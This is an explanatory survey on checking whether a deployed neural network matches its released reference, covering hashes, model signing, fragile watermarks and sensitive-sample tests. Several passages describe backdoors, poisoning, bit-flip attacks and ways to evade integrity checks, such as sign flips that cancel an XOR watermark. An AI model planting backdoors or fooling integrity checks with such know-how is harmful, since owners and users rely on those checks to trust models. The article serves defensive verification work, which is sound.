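# Checking the integrity of neural networks with white-box, grey-box and black-box access

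## What does it mean for a neural network to be intact?

A neural network integrity check tests whether the network now running is the one its owner released. This can be in doubt because one party often trains a network, another hosts it and a third relies on it. For example, a hospital may upload a diagnostic network to a cloud company, a manufacturer may buy a sealed network for a sensor, or a programmer may pay a web service for each answer from a language model. All of them depend on a network that somebody else could have changed, and most of them cannot look inside the running copy.

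The *reference model* is the network as its owner released it, and the *deployed model* is the network that answers queries. The *owner* made the model or holds the rights to it, the *provider* runs it for others, and the *verifier* checks its integrity. One party may fill two of these roles.

### Weights, scores, labels and the decision boundary

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called *weights*. *VerIDeep* (He, Zhang and Lee, 2018) writes the function as y = f(θ, x), where θ stands for all the weights and x is the input, such as the pixels of a photograph. The input passes through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds a constant and applies a simple non-linear function. A last step turns the final layer's numbers into *class scores*, one per class, which are positive and add up to 1. The class with the highest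 score is the *label*. Training adjusts θ until the outputs fit a set of examples with known answers.

Consider a lender's very small neural network with two classes, "approve" and "refuse", and two inputs, the applicant's income and debt, measured in the same unit. It computes s = 2 × income − debt and gives "approve" a score of 1/(1 + e^(−s)). The score is one half when s = 0, so the line where debt equals twice income separates approvals from refusals. This line is the *decision boundary*, the set of inputs at which a classifier switches from one class to another. Now suppose someone secretly changes the weight on income from 2 to 1.8.

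| Income, debt | "Approve" score before | "Approve" score after | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0.73 | 0.69 | approve, both times |
| 1, 1.9 | 0.525 | 0.475 | approve, then refuse |
| 0, 1 | 0.27 | 0.27 | refuse, both times |

A verifier's ability to detect a change depends on its access to the network. With *white-box access*, meaning the architecture and all the weights, the verifier can read the 1.8 directly. With *grey-box access*, meaning detailed scores or some internal values but not the weights, it can detect the change using either of the first two applicants. *Black-box access* means only sending inputs and reading outputs, and it is called *label-only* if the output is just the top class. A label-only verifier can detect the change only with the applicant near the boundary. The applicant with no income doesn't help any verifier who cannot read the weights, because the altered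 weight is multiplied by zero.

A *test input* is an input chosen because its output is likely to change if the model does, and *sensitivity* is how strongly an input's output reacts to a change in the weights. *PublicCheck* (Wang, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2022) is based on the idea that tampering shifts the decision boundary, so that some inputs near it change class. This is clearly true in the toy example. In a large network it is a reasonable assumption, but it isn't guaranteed, because the boundary may move in a region far from the inputs the verifier picked.

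### Sameness is not safety

Integrity, then, is sameness with a reference model. How strict the sameness should be is less obvious than it looks.

In the strictest sense, a neural network is intact if none of its files have changed. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from an industry coalition on AI security, says that a model may consist of weights, configuration files, a tokenizer (the component that cuts text into units) and more. It recommends that the producer sign a single list of hashes covering all these files. A hash is a short value that changes if the file changes. By this definition, replacing the tokenizer breaks integrity even if the weights stay the same.

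A verifier who never gets the files has to compare behaviour instead. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so two runs of the same model can differ. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) therefore tests whether the reference model and the deployed model produce the same distribution of outputs. *API-TAIL* (2026), a method for auditing language models sold over the internet, uses a still looser standard, because honest providers make different engineering choices that an audit against one particular installation would flag as fraud. It limits *false alarms*, which are intact models flagged as changed, to at most 10% for every honest provider in its evaluation. The *missing rate* is the share of changed models that a check fails to flag. Under a looser definition of "same", more small changes count as intact, so the check isn't meant to catch them.

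None of these definitions covers the quality of the model. A valid signature assures a buyer that the model is the one the producer meant to release, but CoSAI states that it does not guarantee performance, fairness or robustness. An intact model can even contain a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that only somebody with the right key or trigger can set off. *ROBBIN* (2026), a study of attacks on memory chips, distinguishes backdoors that attackers plant during training from those they plant by altering the weights of a finished model. Integrity checks can catch only the second kind, because a backdoor planted before release is also in the reference model, so the deployed model matches it and passes the check.

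Inspection before release cannot catch every backdoor. *ROBBIN* describes training-time backdoors as detectable by examining the dataset or through anomaly detection, but this does not hold in general. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves that, for one class of networks, a dishonest trainer can hide a backdoor even from someone who reads every weight. These networks begin with a fixed random matrix that compresses n input numbers to m. The trainer draws this matrix in a special way that gives them a secret vector z. Adding z to any input barely changes the output, so the trainer can produce pairs of distant inputs with nearly the same output. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody else can find pairs with comparably close outputs in a feasible time. The weights of honest and backdoored networks follow nearly the same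 distribution, with a gap on the order of √(m/n) up to logarithmic factors, and no test can tell them apart with a larger advantage than that, regardless of computing power.

The theorem applies only to networks with the frozen random first layer, later layers that neither greatly shrink nor greatly amplify differences between inputs, and whole-number inputs. The backdoor also makes different inputs look alike, which does not necessarily let the attacker choose the label. Even so, the theorem shows that white-box access alone is not enough to determine whether a model is safe.

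A network can fail a check without anything bad having happened. An owner's update, for example, fails until the verifier replaces the reference model. In a compression result cited by He and colleagues, VGG-16, a well-known image classifier, shrank 49-fold and lost only 0.33% of accuracy. Most users would never notice the difference, though one who paid for the full model might still object.

### What the changes look like

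*Michscan* (Paul and Zuzak, 2025), a paper mainly about checking small devices by their power draw, sorts attacks on integrity into trojans, poisoning and fault injection. The list should also include changes that a provider makes to save money.

A *trojan* is a backdoor that makes a network misbehave only when the input contains a particular trigger. He et al. give the example of a face-recognition network that identifies people correctly unless they wear a particular pair of glasses, in which case it always returns the same wrong name. The attacker usually inserts the trojan by retraining the network on doctored examples. The verifier does not know the trigger, so testing with ordinary photographs does not reveal the trojan.

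*Poisoned fine-tuning* also means further training on bad data, but the attacker's aim is to make the network give wrong answers for a class of ordinary inputs. In one of the attacks that He and colleagues reproduced, a traffic-sign network that had been 95.6% accurate then misread 98.6% of stop signs. A more specific version of the attack made it misread 87.3% of stop signs as speed-limit signs. A verifier who happened to test the right class could find this damage.

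An attacker can alter a neural network without any training by flipping bits in the memory that holds its weights. Reading one row of a memory chip very rapidly can leak charge from the neighbouring row and turn a stored 0 into a 1, an effect known as Rowhammer. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, did this to the memory of a graphics processor and cut the accuracy of five image classifiers by between 56% and 80%, with a single flip in each case. The flip does so much damage because it changes the top bit of a weight's exponent, which in the 16-bit format these models used can multiply a small weight by 65,536, turning 0.01 into about 655. The attack assumes that the attacker shares the processor with the victim and that error correction is off. A loss of accuracy that large is easy to spot. Li, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, report the more worrying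 result that one flipped bit in a full-precision model is enough to plant a backdoor.

A provider may also change a model to save money. It can store each weight with fewer bits (*quantization*), prune the weights that matter least, or serve a different model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) examines providers that store each weight in 4 bits instead of the reference model's 16, which cuts storage to a quarter. *API-TAIL* considers a provider that sends a fraction of requests to a cheaper substitute, such as an older release or a smaller model from the same family. A small fraction is hard for a verifier to detect because most answers still come from the advertised model.

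These changes affect the weights very differently. Retraining a network to insert a trojan may alter nearly all of them, and quantization changes nearly all of them slightly. In the test cases Paul and Zuzak built, poisoning changed only the final layer and the bit-flip attack altered four weights. A method's detection rate for one kind of change is therefore a poor guide to its rate for another.

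### Who checks whom

In the simplest situation, an owner uploads a model to a cloud host and keeps a copy. The owner can then verify the hosted model by comparing its outputs with those of the reference copy, which can be computed in advance for any input. The host can gain by compressing the model and charging for the full one. Outsiders may also gain by altering the model in transit or in storage, for instance by changing a face classifier so that it lets them through a door. Asking the host for a hash does not help much because, as He et al. note, a dishonest host can return the hash of the original file, or the file itself, while serving a different model.

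Checking is harder for a licensee who buys a network inside a wearable, a remote sensor or a medical instrument. The owner seals the weights to protect its intellectual property, so only the owner has the reference model in readable form. The obvious threat is an attacker who reaches the device after installation, perhaps to get past an access control or to keep the device from detecting something. Paul and Zuzak also worry that the owner might tamper with the model and then supply a test that conceals the change. They assume that the model is intact at purchase, in a controlled setting, and use the device's behaviour at that moment as the standard, which will be wrong if the model had already been altered.

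The customer of an API (a service that answers queries over the internet) may or may not have a reference model. Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models, so anyone with enough hardware can run the reference. Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models in the summer of 2024 and found that 11 served a different distribution from Meta's weights. For closed models, the customer can at best query the official service and compare. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers of access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini. They found 17 such services in use across 187 research papers. They audited 24 endpoints from three of the services, and 11 of the 24 failed a test of identity. On a medical benchmark, what the resellers sold as Gemini-2.5-flash was about 37% accurate, compared with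 83.82% for Google's own service.

A reseller can profit by charging for an expensive model and running a cheap one, but Zhang and colleagues do not infer this motive from the mismatch. Lower accuracy shows that an endpoint fails to reproduce the official one, but not why. Even a close match with another known model is evidence of substitution rather than proof, and it does not establish what the operator intended. The 24 endpoints also come from popular services that the researchers chose, so the share is not an estimate for the whole market.

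### Access to build a test, access to run it

Paul and Zuzak classify earlier integrity checks by how much of the model the user can see. White-box checks need the architecture and all the parameters, and the owner typically has to modify the model to carry a watermark or similar signature. Grey-box checks need some internal values, namely the numbers that enter the final layer, and the owner generates the special inputs. They call the remaining class "limited black-box". The user sees no parameters, but a cooperative owner must still produce the test, and the test inputs may reveal details of the model. They say all three classes assume that the owner is willing and honest. An owner worried about its intellectual property may refuse to help, and one with something to hide may rig the test.

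The word "limited" is ambiguous there, because a label-only test that nobody can construct without the weights is black-box in one sense and white-box in another. The classification also treats sensitive samples, which are inputs optimised for high sensitivity, as grey-box, whereas He and colleagues, who introduced them, describe generating them as white-box and using them as black-box. Both descriptions make sense if we distinguish *build access*, what the maker of a test needs from the reference model, from *run access*, what the verifier needs from the deployed model.

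| Check | Build access (reference model) | Run access (deployed model) |
|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | all the weights | class scores, or labels alone |
| Wang and colleagues | queries only, plus a sample of training data | labels |
| *API-TAIL* | all the weights, to compute how likely each returned text is | returned text |
| Paul and Zuzak | the sealed device in a known good state | the device's power draw |

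An owner checking a host can use a method that requires extensive access to the network to build the test, because the owner already has the weights. A licensee may be unable to use such a method, or may have to accept a test that the owner made.

Checks can therefore be compared on three things. The first is access, which should be stated separately for building the check and for running it. The second is trust, meaning whose honesty the result depends on. Wang and colleagues need only queries to build their test, but the developer must first give the model and the sampled training data to an independent server that everyone has to trust. The third is *leakage*, meaning what a check discloses about the model to someone who did not already know it. In the lender's network, the applicant with an income of 1 and a debt of 1.9 was the only one whose label exposed the change, because she was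 next to the boundary. Anyone who receives her as a test input and knows why the owner chose her also learns roughly where that boundary is.

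## What can a verifier who holds the weights establish?

A verifier who can read the weights can compare them with the reference model's without running any test inputs. This comparison also catches changes that hardly any query would reveal. Suppose someone raises the lender's weight on income from 2 to 2.00000024, the next number that a 32-bit format can hold. Almost every applicant gets the same answer as before, but the comparison detects the change because the two files differ in one bit.

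### How a hash and a signature check a file

Comparing two files bit by bit requires having both, but a hash function removes the need for the second. SHA-256, the usual choice, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit *digest*. It processes the file in blocks and mixes each block into a running value, so flipping a single bit of the file changes about half the bits of the digest. Two different files can share a digest, because there are more possible files than digests. But the chance of an accidental match is about 1 in 2^256, and nobody knows a practical way to produce one on purpose. The missing rate is therefore effectively zero, whether the change is a trojan or a rounding error.

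The verifier still needs a digest to compare against. If the digest sits next to the model in the same online folder, an attacker who can replace the model can replace the digest too. A digital signature solves this problem with a pair of keys. Only the holder of the private key can make the signature, and anyone with the public key can check it. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe an open format for signing whole models, in which a check goes like this:

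1. The owner computes the digest of every file in the model and lists the digests in a manifest.
2. The owner signs the manifest with the private key and publishes the signature as a separate file.
3. The verifier downloads the model and the signature, and checks the signature with the owner's public key.
4. The verifier recomputes every digest from the downloaded files and compares it with the manifest.

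One small signature thus covers a model of any size, and the model itself stays as it was.

Many software teams already record digests, but Nesbitt (2026) argues in *Signing is for the bad days* that a digest shows only that a file has not changed since the digest was recorded. If an attacker had already swapped the file by then, the digest will match the wrong file. A signature ties the file to whoever held the key, which makes no visible difference until someone breaks into a server.

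A valid signature can accompany the wrong model. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, points out that an attacker who controls the storage can substitute an older release, or a different model by the same owner, and the signature on it will be genuine. The verifier therefore has to check the model's name and version as well as the signer. The attacker can also delete the signature, so a missing signature has to count as a failure. Anyone who steals the private key can sign any model.

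### Who signs models today

Signing tools made for models are recent. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first stable version of an open-source tool in April 2025, and the OMS format followed in June. Despite its stable version number, the package page for Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), released that October, still carries the label "alpha".

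Sigstore is a project that lets owners sign models without having to guard a private key for years. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the owner logs in with an ordinary online identity and receives a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate then go into a public log. A rogue employee could still sign a model in the company's name, but anyone monitoring the log would see the signature.

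Among the large distributors, NVIDIA has gone furthest. According to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, since March 2025 the company has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a more ambitious prototype by Google for Kaggle, a site where anyone can share models. In the prototype, Kaggle signs each model during upload, using the uploader's identity, and then displays a "signed" status. This is convenient, but users who rely on the displayed status are trusting Kaggle to have run the check. They can instead download the signature and verify it themselves.

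Adoption looks limited elsewhere. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) reports that Hugging Face, the largest public repository, hosts more than 2 million models, and that many repositories offer limited cryptographic assurance of where a model came from or how it has changed. Kliukovkin finds that producers have begun to sign their models, but the platforms that run them mostly leave verification as a manual step. A study of software signing, *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024), found that requiring signatures increased their number and that dedicated tools improved their quality. Tools for signing models now exist, but most repositories don't require signatures.

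### When an honest copy fails the check

A hash is reliable because it detects any change to a file, so it also flags harmless conversions. The lender's weight of 2 takes four bytes in a 32-bit format and two bytes in a 16-bit format. The number is the same, but the files differ, so their digests do too. The mismatch is a false alarm if "same" means "behaves the same".

People who run language models on their own computers rarely run the file that the owner signed. They run a quantized version, usually made by a third party. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, asked whether an outsider could verify such a version by repeating the quantization and comparing digests. They took the 200 most downloaded Hugging Face repositories for GGUF, a common format for quantized models, and found 198 that contained usable files. For 148 of these, the original weights and any calibration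 data were available, by a generous rule that counts a fine-tuned model's parent as its original. None recorded the publisher's full quantization environment, such as the compiler and its settings. By the study's strict standard, none of the 198 could be independently verified.

The missing details are small. Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild eight quantized files from four repositories whose descriptions were unusually complete. Using only the published information, they could reproduce one. In a typical failure, a default build on an Arm computer matched 140 of the model's 335 tensors (arrays of weights, such as one layer's matrix). The publisher had stored some tensors at higher precision than the named preset specifies, and copying those choices from the file raised the count to 193. The rest differed because of rounding. To compute a × b + c, a processor can round after the multiplication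 and again after the addition, or only once at the end. The two results occasionally differ in the last digit, and then the quantizer picks a slightly different scale for a block of weights. When they switched off single rounding, all 335 tensors matched.

With both details supplied, seven of the eight files matched bit for bit on a PC processor and five on an Arm processor. The rounding option hardly affects quality. In one model, switching it off changed perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 10.744 to 10.750, which is within the margin of error. So publishers could make such files verifiable with almost no extra work or loss of quality, by recording a few settings and supplying the calibration file they used. The calibration file has to come from the publisher, because when Liu and Tsai recomputed it from the same text, the result differed slightly and changed 141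 of the 335 tensors.

If the third party signs the quantized file, the signature proves only who made it, since someone who plants a backdoor during quantization can sign the result just as validly. Accepting small differences as honest rounding can also let tampering through. Liu and Tsai found that, in the environments they tested, tampering with up to about 0.2% of the weights could fall within honest variation if the edits were small and evenly spread, and their statistics did not detect a targeted edit at all. Even an exact rebuild can miss an attack, because an attacker can design full-precision weights that behave well until somebody quantizes them, and the rebuild will reproduce the bad model.

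### Marks hidden in the weights

A single digest for a whole file also cannot show where the damage is or repair it. *Fragile watermarks* are meant to do both. A fragile watermark is a pattern that the owner writes into the weights so that any later edit breaks it, whereas a copyright watermark should survive edits.

*Adaptive White-Box Watermarking with Self-Mutual Check Parameters in Deep Neural Networks* (Gao, Yin and colleagues, 2023) explains the design problem with two schemes that fail. In the first, the owner sets the last bit of every weight to 1. Careless editing will disturb this pattern, but an attacker can set all the last bits back to 1 afterwards. In the second, the owner copies the first half of each weight into the second half. An attacker can then change both halves in the same way, and if only one half has changed, the verifier cannot tell which is correct. A good mark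 therefore has to depend on the contents of the weights, link different weights to each other and involve a secret key.

The owner needs somewhere to write the mark, and the usual place is the end of each number. A 32-bit floating-point weight consists of a sign bit, eight exponent bits and 23 fraction bits. Writing e for the power of two and F for the fraction bits read as a whole number, its value is

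w = ± 2^e × (1 + F / 2^23).

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *DNN self-embedding watermarking*, hide data in the 12 lowest bits of every weight. This changes F by at most 2^12 − 1 = 4,095. The relative change in the weight is largest when F is close to zero, at no more than 4,095 / 8,388,608, or about 0.05%. The lender's weight of 2 would become 2.00098 at worst. The owner can use the hidden authentication data to find which block of weights has changed, and the hidden reference data to partly restore it. According to Gao, Yin and colleagues, the scheme detects all tampering.

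Their own scheme uses more room. It protects the 11 leading bits of each weight: the sign, the exponent and two fraction bits. A secret key determines the order of the weights in a circle. Each weight stores a combination of its own leading bits, the previous weight's leading bits and the key, plus a short checksum of itself. If a weight fails its checksum, the verifier can work out its leading bits from the next weight in the circle, unless that weight is damaged too. When 20% of the weights have changed at random, about a fifth of those are followed by another changed weight, which helps explain why the researchers claim good recovery only below that rate. A newer scheme, *GHCW* (2025), is claimed to tolerate tampering with up to 70% of the weights.

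The check bits take up the last 20 bits of each weight, which can change its value by as much as 12.5%. Gao, Yin and colleagues compensate by using training to adjust one further bit per weight. They compared the effect on ResNet50, a 50-layer image classifier that was 73.93% accurate without a mark.

| Scheme | Bits overwritten per weight | Largest shift of a weight | ResNet50 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
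| Zhao and colleagues | 12 | 0.05% | 73.62% |
| Gao, Yin and colleagues, before adjustment | 20 | 12.5% | 58.27% |
| Gao, Yin and colleagues, after adjustment | 21 | 25% | 74.01% |

The last figure is probably slightly optimistic. The adjustment procedure keeps a change if it improves accuracy on the test images, so they are no longer an independent measure. The adjusted model also differs from the one the owner trained, even if it scores just as well. Lyu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Difference Contraction Watermarking for Static Deep Neural Networks*, regard this permanent change as incompatible with integrity checking and propose a mark that the verifier can remove to recover the original weights exactly.

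Reading the weights does not guarantee that a watermark check catches every change. *A Survey of Fragile Model Watermarking* (Gao, Cheng and Yin, 2024) notes that a 2021 scheme by Botta and co-workers fell short of 100% detection, which loses much of the advantage of white-box access. The circular scheme, at least in its published form, also has a gap because it combines the leading bits by XOR, so two flips cancel out. If an attacker flips the sign of every weight in a layer, each combination contains two flipped signs and stays the same. The checksum is a remainder after division by 512, and the sign bit contributes a multiple of 512, so the checksum does not change either. Flipping every sign in the final layer reverses the ranking of the classes. This example suggests that owners should substitute a stronger function, an option the researchers mention.

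A verifier can locate damage without a watermark. Gao, Yin and colleagues say a hash cannot do this, but that is true only of a single hash of the whole model. Liu and Tsai computed a separate digest for each tensor and could see exactly which tensors differed, without altering the model. An owner with a backup can then restore the damaged part completely. The remaining advantage of a watermark is that it is stored in the model itself, which may be useful on a remote device that has neither a backup nor a connection.

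### Weights that change in memory

These checks only show the state of the weights at the time of the check. An attacker who uses Rowhammer after the model has loaded leaves the file on disk untouched. To detect such attacks, a check has to read the weights in memory repeatedly while the model runs.

The survey describes a defence of this kind that Li and co-workers published in 2021. They compute check bits for groups of weights in advance and keep them in a separate memory, where an attack on the weights does not reach them. While the network runs, the device recomputes the bits from the weights it is using. If a group's bits don't match, the device sets all the weights in that group to zero. This works well against the most damaging flips. If a flip turns a weight of 0.01 into 655, that weight swamps everything else in the layer, and setting it to zero reduces the error to 0.01. The network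 also loses the undamaged weights in the group. Smaller groups reduce that loss but require more check bits.

The defence needs extra hardware and slows the network's answers, according to the survey, and Li and co-workers designed it for one specific family of bit-flip attacks. The need for speed also limits how thorough such a check can be. A simple checksum takes much less computation than SHA-256 but is easier to fool. For example, if the check bits only record the sum of a group of weights, an attacker can raise one weight and lower another by the same amount without changing the sum. These faster checks therefore don't have the near-zero missing rate of a cryptographic hash.

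### The checked file and the model that answers

He and colleagues noted that a dishonest host can return the right hash while serving a different model. Even an honest provider has to make sure it serves the same file it checked, as Kliukovkin shows for KServe, an open-source platform for running models on clusters of computers. Whenever KServe starts a new copy of a model, a small program usually downloads the weights from a storage address and passes them to the server. KServe doesn't compare the weights with an expected digest, so if an attacker has broken into the storage, or somebody has pointed the address at another file, the server runs whatever weights it receives.

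Kliukovkin proposes putting the check in the downloading program because no other part of the platform handles every byte. For a 140-gigabyte file, about the size of a language model with 70 billion weights, hashing during the download added less than 0.1% to the delivery time, while hashing afterwards added 53% because the computer had to read the whole file from the disk again. These measurements come from a single machine and cover the digest but not the signature. KServe's developers were still reviewing the proposal when Kliukovkin published it.

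After the program verifies the files, other programs running alongside the server may still be able to alter them in storage. If only the server restarts, it reads the files again without a new check. Kliukovkin handles this by assuming that the machine, its operating software and the neighbouring programs are trustworthy, but the provider controls all of these. The design therefore protects a provider against outsiders but does not protect a customer against the provider.

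A customer could rule out a copied hash by sending a fresh random number and asking for the hash of that number followed by the whole model file. The provider cannot look up the answer, so it needs the file to compute it. The customer also needs the file, or the owner's help, to check the answer. But no question about the file can establish which model produced an earlier diagnosis, because the provider can have the file without running it.

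Sharif notes, in a proposal that the Internet Engineering Task Force has not adopted as a standard, that no production system signs each output in a way that binds it to a model version. Even if one did, a signature made with the provider's own key would prove only that the provider had claimed the answer came from that version. To check whether the answers come from the file, a verifier must test the answers themselves, as PublicCheck does, or rely on a cryptographic proof or hardware attestation.

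### Trust and leakage

Verifiers with a signed file on their own computer need to trust only that the owner kept the private key safe, that they have the right public key, and that their own software works. A fragile watermark requires more trust, because whoever checks it needs the secret key, and anyone with that key can edit the model and then write a new, valid mark. If an owner gives a provider the key to run the checks, the provider can also alter the model and still pass them.

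Recomputing a digest or reading a mark requires the complete weights, so both methods leak a working copy of the model to the verifier. This does no harm if the owner has already published the weights. For a sealed diagnostic network or a commercial language model, it rules out both methods unless the owner does the checking or everyone agrees on an auditor who may see the weights.

The published digest reveals almost nothing about a large model, although anyone who obtains a leaked file can use the digest to confirm that the file is genuine. But if a model is very small, a competitor could recover its weights from the digest by trial and error. If the lender published the digest of its two weights, and a competitor guessed that both lay between −10 and 10 with one decimal place, there would be only 40,401 pairs to try. A laptop could hash them all in less than a second and find the match.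 A commitment prevents this by hashing the weights together with a secret random number.

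## What do scores and internal values add to a check?

A verifier who cannot read the deployed weights can still learn about them from the model's answers, and can learn more if the answers include class scores or values from inside the network. *Sensitive-Sample Fingerprinting of Deep Neural Networks* (He, Zhang and Lee, 2019) presents the main example, a check for owners who upload an image classifier to a cloud host. It uses *sensitive samples*, which are inputs optimised to make the model's output highly sensitive to changes in the weights.

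### How to compute a sensitive input

The owner wants an input x to which the altered network responds differently from the reference model. Write W for the weights under consideration, Δw for the unknown change to them, and f_i for the score of class i. The quantity to maximise is the total squared change in the scores:

Σ_i [f_i(W + Δw, x) − f_i(W, x)]².

The owner cannot compute this without knowing Δw. For a small change, however, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

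f_i(W + Δw, x) − f_i(W, x) ≈ g_i · Δw,

where g_i is the gradient of score i, a list of numbers showing how fast the score moves as each weight moves. He and colleagues then drop Δw and maximise the squared length of the gradients, added up over the classes:

S(x) = Σ_i ‖g_i‖².

Dropping Δw works on average but not in every case. The squared change in a score is approximately ‖g_i‖² × ‖Δw‖² × cos²θ, where θ is the angle between the gradient g_i and the weight change Δw. If Δw points in a random direction, the average of cos²θ is the same for every input, so the input with the longest gradients has the largest expected squared change in its scores. But a particular Δw can be perpendicular to a gradient, and then it has no first-order effect on the corresponding score.

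The search starts from a natural image and repeatedly adjusts the pixels in the direction that increases S, clipping each pixel to the valid range 0 to 255. It stops after 1,000 steps, or earlier if the image differs too much from the original. The change is limited because a host that recognised the tests could answer them with an intact copy of the model. Each image took 3.2 seconds to compute on a single graphics card.

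This kind of search finds a nearby peak of S, which may not be the highest. *Sensitive Samples Revisited* (Docena, Wahl and colleagues, 2021) instead uses a constraint solver, a program that searches systematically for inputs meeting a formal description. The owner can use it to look for inputs that would expose a particular kind of attack. Solvers are slow on neural networks, so the method divides the search space into parts and explores them on a schedule.

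### Why the search moves towards the decision boundary

In the lender's network, sensitive inputs tend to lie near the decision boundary. Let p be the network's "approve" score. The derivative of p with respect to a weight has size p(1 − p) × x, where x is the input that the weight multiplies, here income or debt. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 on the boundary, where p = 0.5, and about 0.01 at p = 0.99. For the same income and debt, the derivative would therefore be about 25 times as large on the boundary as at p = 0.99, and S, which squares the derivative, would be more than 600 times as large.

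The applicant with an income of 1 and a debt of 1.9 had a score of 0.525. The formula predicts that lowering the income weight by 0.2 will change her score by 0.249 × 1 × (−0.2), or about −0.05. Her score fell to 0.475, as predicted.

The size of x matters too. An applicant with an income of 10 and a debt of 19.9 also starts at 0.525, but the same tampering cuts that score to 0.13. The search can therefore increase S by making the inputs larger as well as by approaching the boundary. This fits a result in *VerIDeep*, the earlier and longer version of the paper. He and colleagues computed sensitive inputs for a one-layer face recogniser, and the resulting images were brighter than the originals, with many pixels at their maximum value.

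### Inactive neurons hide changes

The applicant with no income could not reveal a change to the income weight, because the network multiplied that weight by zero. Something similar happens in many larger networks, which use a function called ReLU that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If a neuron (one of the units that make up a layer) outputs zero for some input, the next layer multiplies the weights leading out of that neuron by zero, so an attacker can change those weights by any amount without affecting the answer to that input. Small changes to the weights leading into the neuron usually have no effect either, because its output stays at zero.

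A single input therefore cannot test every weight. He and colleagues compute a pool of 500 sensitive inputs and select a few that together activate as many neurons as possible. They first take the input that activates the most neurons, then repeatedly add the one that activates the most neurons not yet covered. In an example from *VerIDeep*, ten inputs chosen this way activated 3,296 of 4,096 neurons in a face recogniser. They could not detect changes to the weights leading out of the other 800.

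### How many inputs it takes

He and colleagues tested the method on a 16-layer face recogniser, a 7-layer traffic-sign classifier and a 7-layer classifier of small photographs. They used only the top label, and counted a change as detected if at least one input received a different label from the altered network. The missing rates were:

| Change to the model | 1 input | 2 inputs | 3 inputs | 8 inputs |
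|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trojan in the face recogniser | 5.93% | 0.22% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Poisoning: stop signs get any wrong label | 12.26% | 0.04% | 0.01% | 0.00% |
| Poisoning: stop signs become speed limits | 2.20% | 0.01% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Compression of the photograph classifier | 48.93% | 15.56% | 4.72% | 0.04% |

Compression was the hardest change to detect. The compressed model was a quarter of the original size, but retraining kept its accuracy at 86.94%, compared with 87.59% before compression, so few labels changed. If eight inputs each had a 48.93% chance of failing to reveal the compression, and failed independently, all eight would fail about 0.33% of the time. The measured rate was much lower, at 0.04%, which suggests that choosing inputs to cover different neurons helps.

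Ordinary images can also detect these changes, but the owner needs more of them. To cut the chance of missing the speed-limit attack to one in a hundred million, the owner would need 309 ordinary images or 3 sensitive ones. For compression, the owner would need 502 or 31. Even for the trojan, 21 ordinary photographs were enough to detect it 99% of the time. The retraining that inserted it had probably also changed the labels the network gave some faces without the trigger. A more careful attacker might avoid this side effect.

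He and colleagues also considered an attacker who knows the method, computes their own sensitive inputs, and trains the altered model to answer them correctly. The extra training moved the model even further from the reference, which made the alteration easier to detect. With one input, the missing rate for the first poisoning attack fell from 12.26% to 4.82%.

These missing rates describe a handful of altered models. As described, the many repetitions of the experiment varied the choice of inputs but not the attack. A rate of one in a hundred million is therefore the chance of choosing a set of inputs that fails to detect one known attack, and the rate for a new attack could be very different.

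The search also maximised sensitivity only to the weights in the last layer because, according to He and colleagues, all existing attacks must modify that layer. But an attacker using Rowhammer can flip a bit in any layer, and Paul and Zuzak built test cases with a single bit changed in an early layer. A sensitive input may still reveal such a change, since an input near the boundary can switch class when anything shifts the final scores, but the missing rates in the table do not measure how often this happens.

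### What more detailed answers add

An API may return more than the top label. He and colleagues compared several forms of output in *VerIDeep*, whose label-only figures differ slightly from the later ones. With a single sensitive input, the missing rates were:

| Output | Trojan | Poisoning, any wrong label | Poisoning, speed limit | Compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top label | 5.9% | 12.3% | 2.1% | 49.7% |
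| Top three labels | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Top class's score, two decimals | 0.4% | 11.2% | 0% | 50.2% |
| All scores, one decimal | 0.2% | 11.2% | 0% | 45.9% |
| All scores, two decimals | 0% | 11.2% | 0% | 28.8% |

The top three labels worked better than any of the rounded scores. The list of three can change while the top label stays the same, for instance when the classes in third and fourth place swap. Their scores are often tiny and close together, so a slight change in the weights can reverse their order. Rounding to one or two decimals hides this order because most of the small scores become zero.

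For the compressed model, the rounded top score did worse than the label. With two inputs, it missed 30.1% of cases, while the label missed 15.3%. He et al. explain that most top scores round to 100% both before and after compression. This comparison presumably used the score alone, since adding the score to the label cannot make a check miss more cases. For the same reason, a verifier should compare everything the API returns.

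### Black-box or grey-box?

Paul and Zuzak class sensitive samples as grey-box rather than black-box. They describe a user who watches the inputs to the last fully connected layer, where a change to any earlier layer will show up.

A check that compares only the inputs to the last layer would miss poisoning confined to that layer, because those inputs do not depend on the layer's own weights. The check by He and colleagues instead compares the final outputs, which depend on every layer. It is label-only if the API returns just the top class and grey-box if the API returns detailed scores.

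### False alarms on a different processor

He and colleagues also claim that their method guarantees zero false alarms. They reason that a neural network is deterministic, so an intact model must always give the recorded answer. This assumes that the host's computer does the arithmetic exactly as the owner's does.

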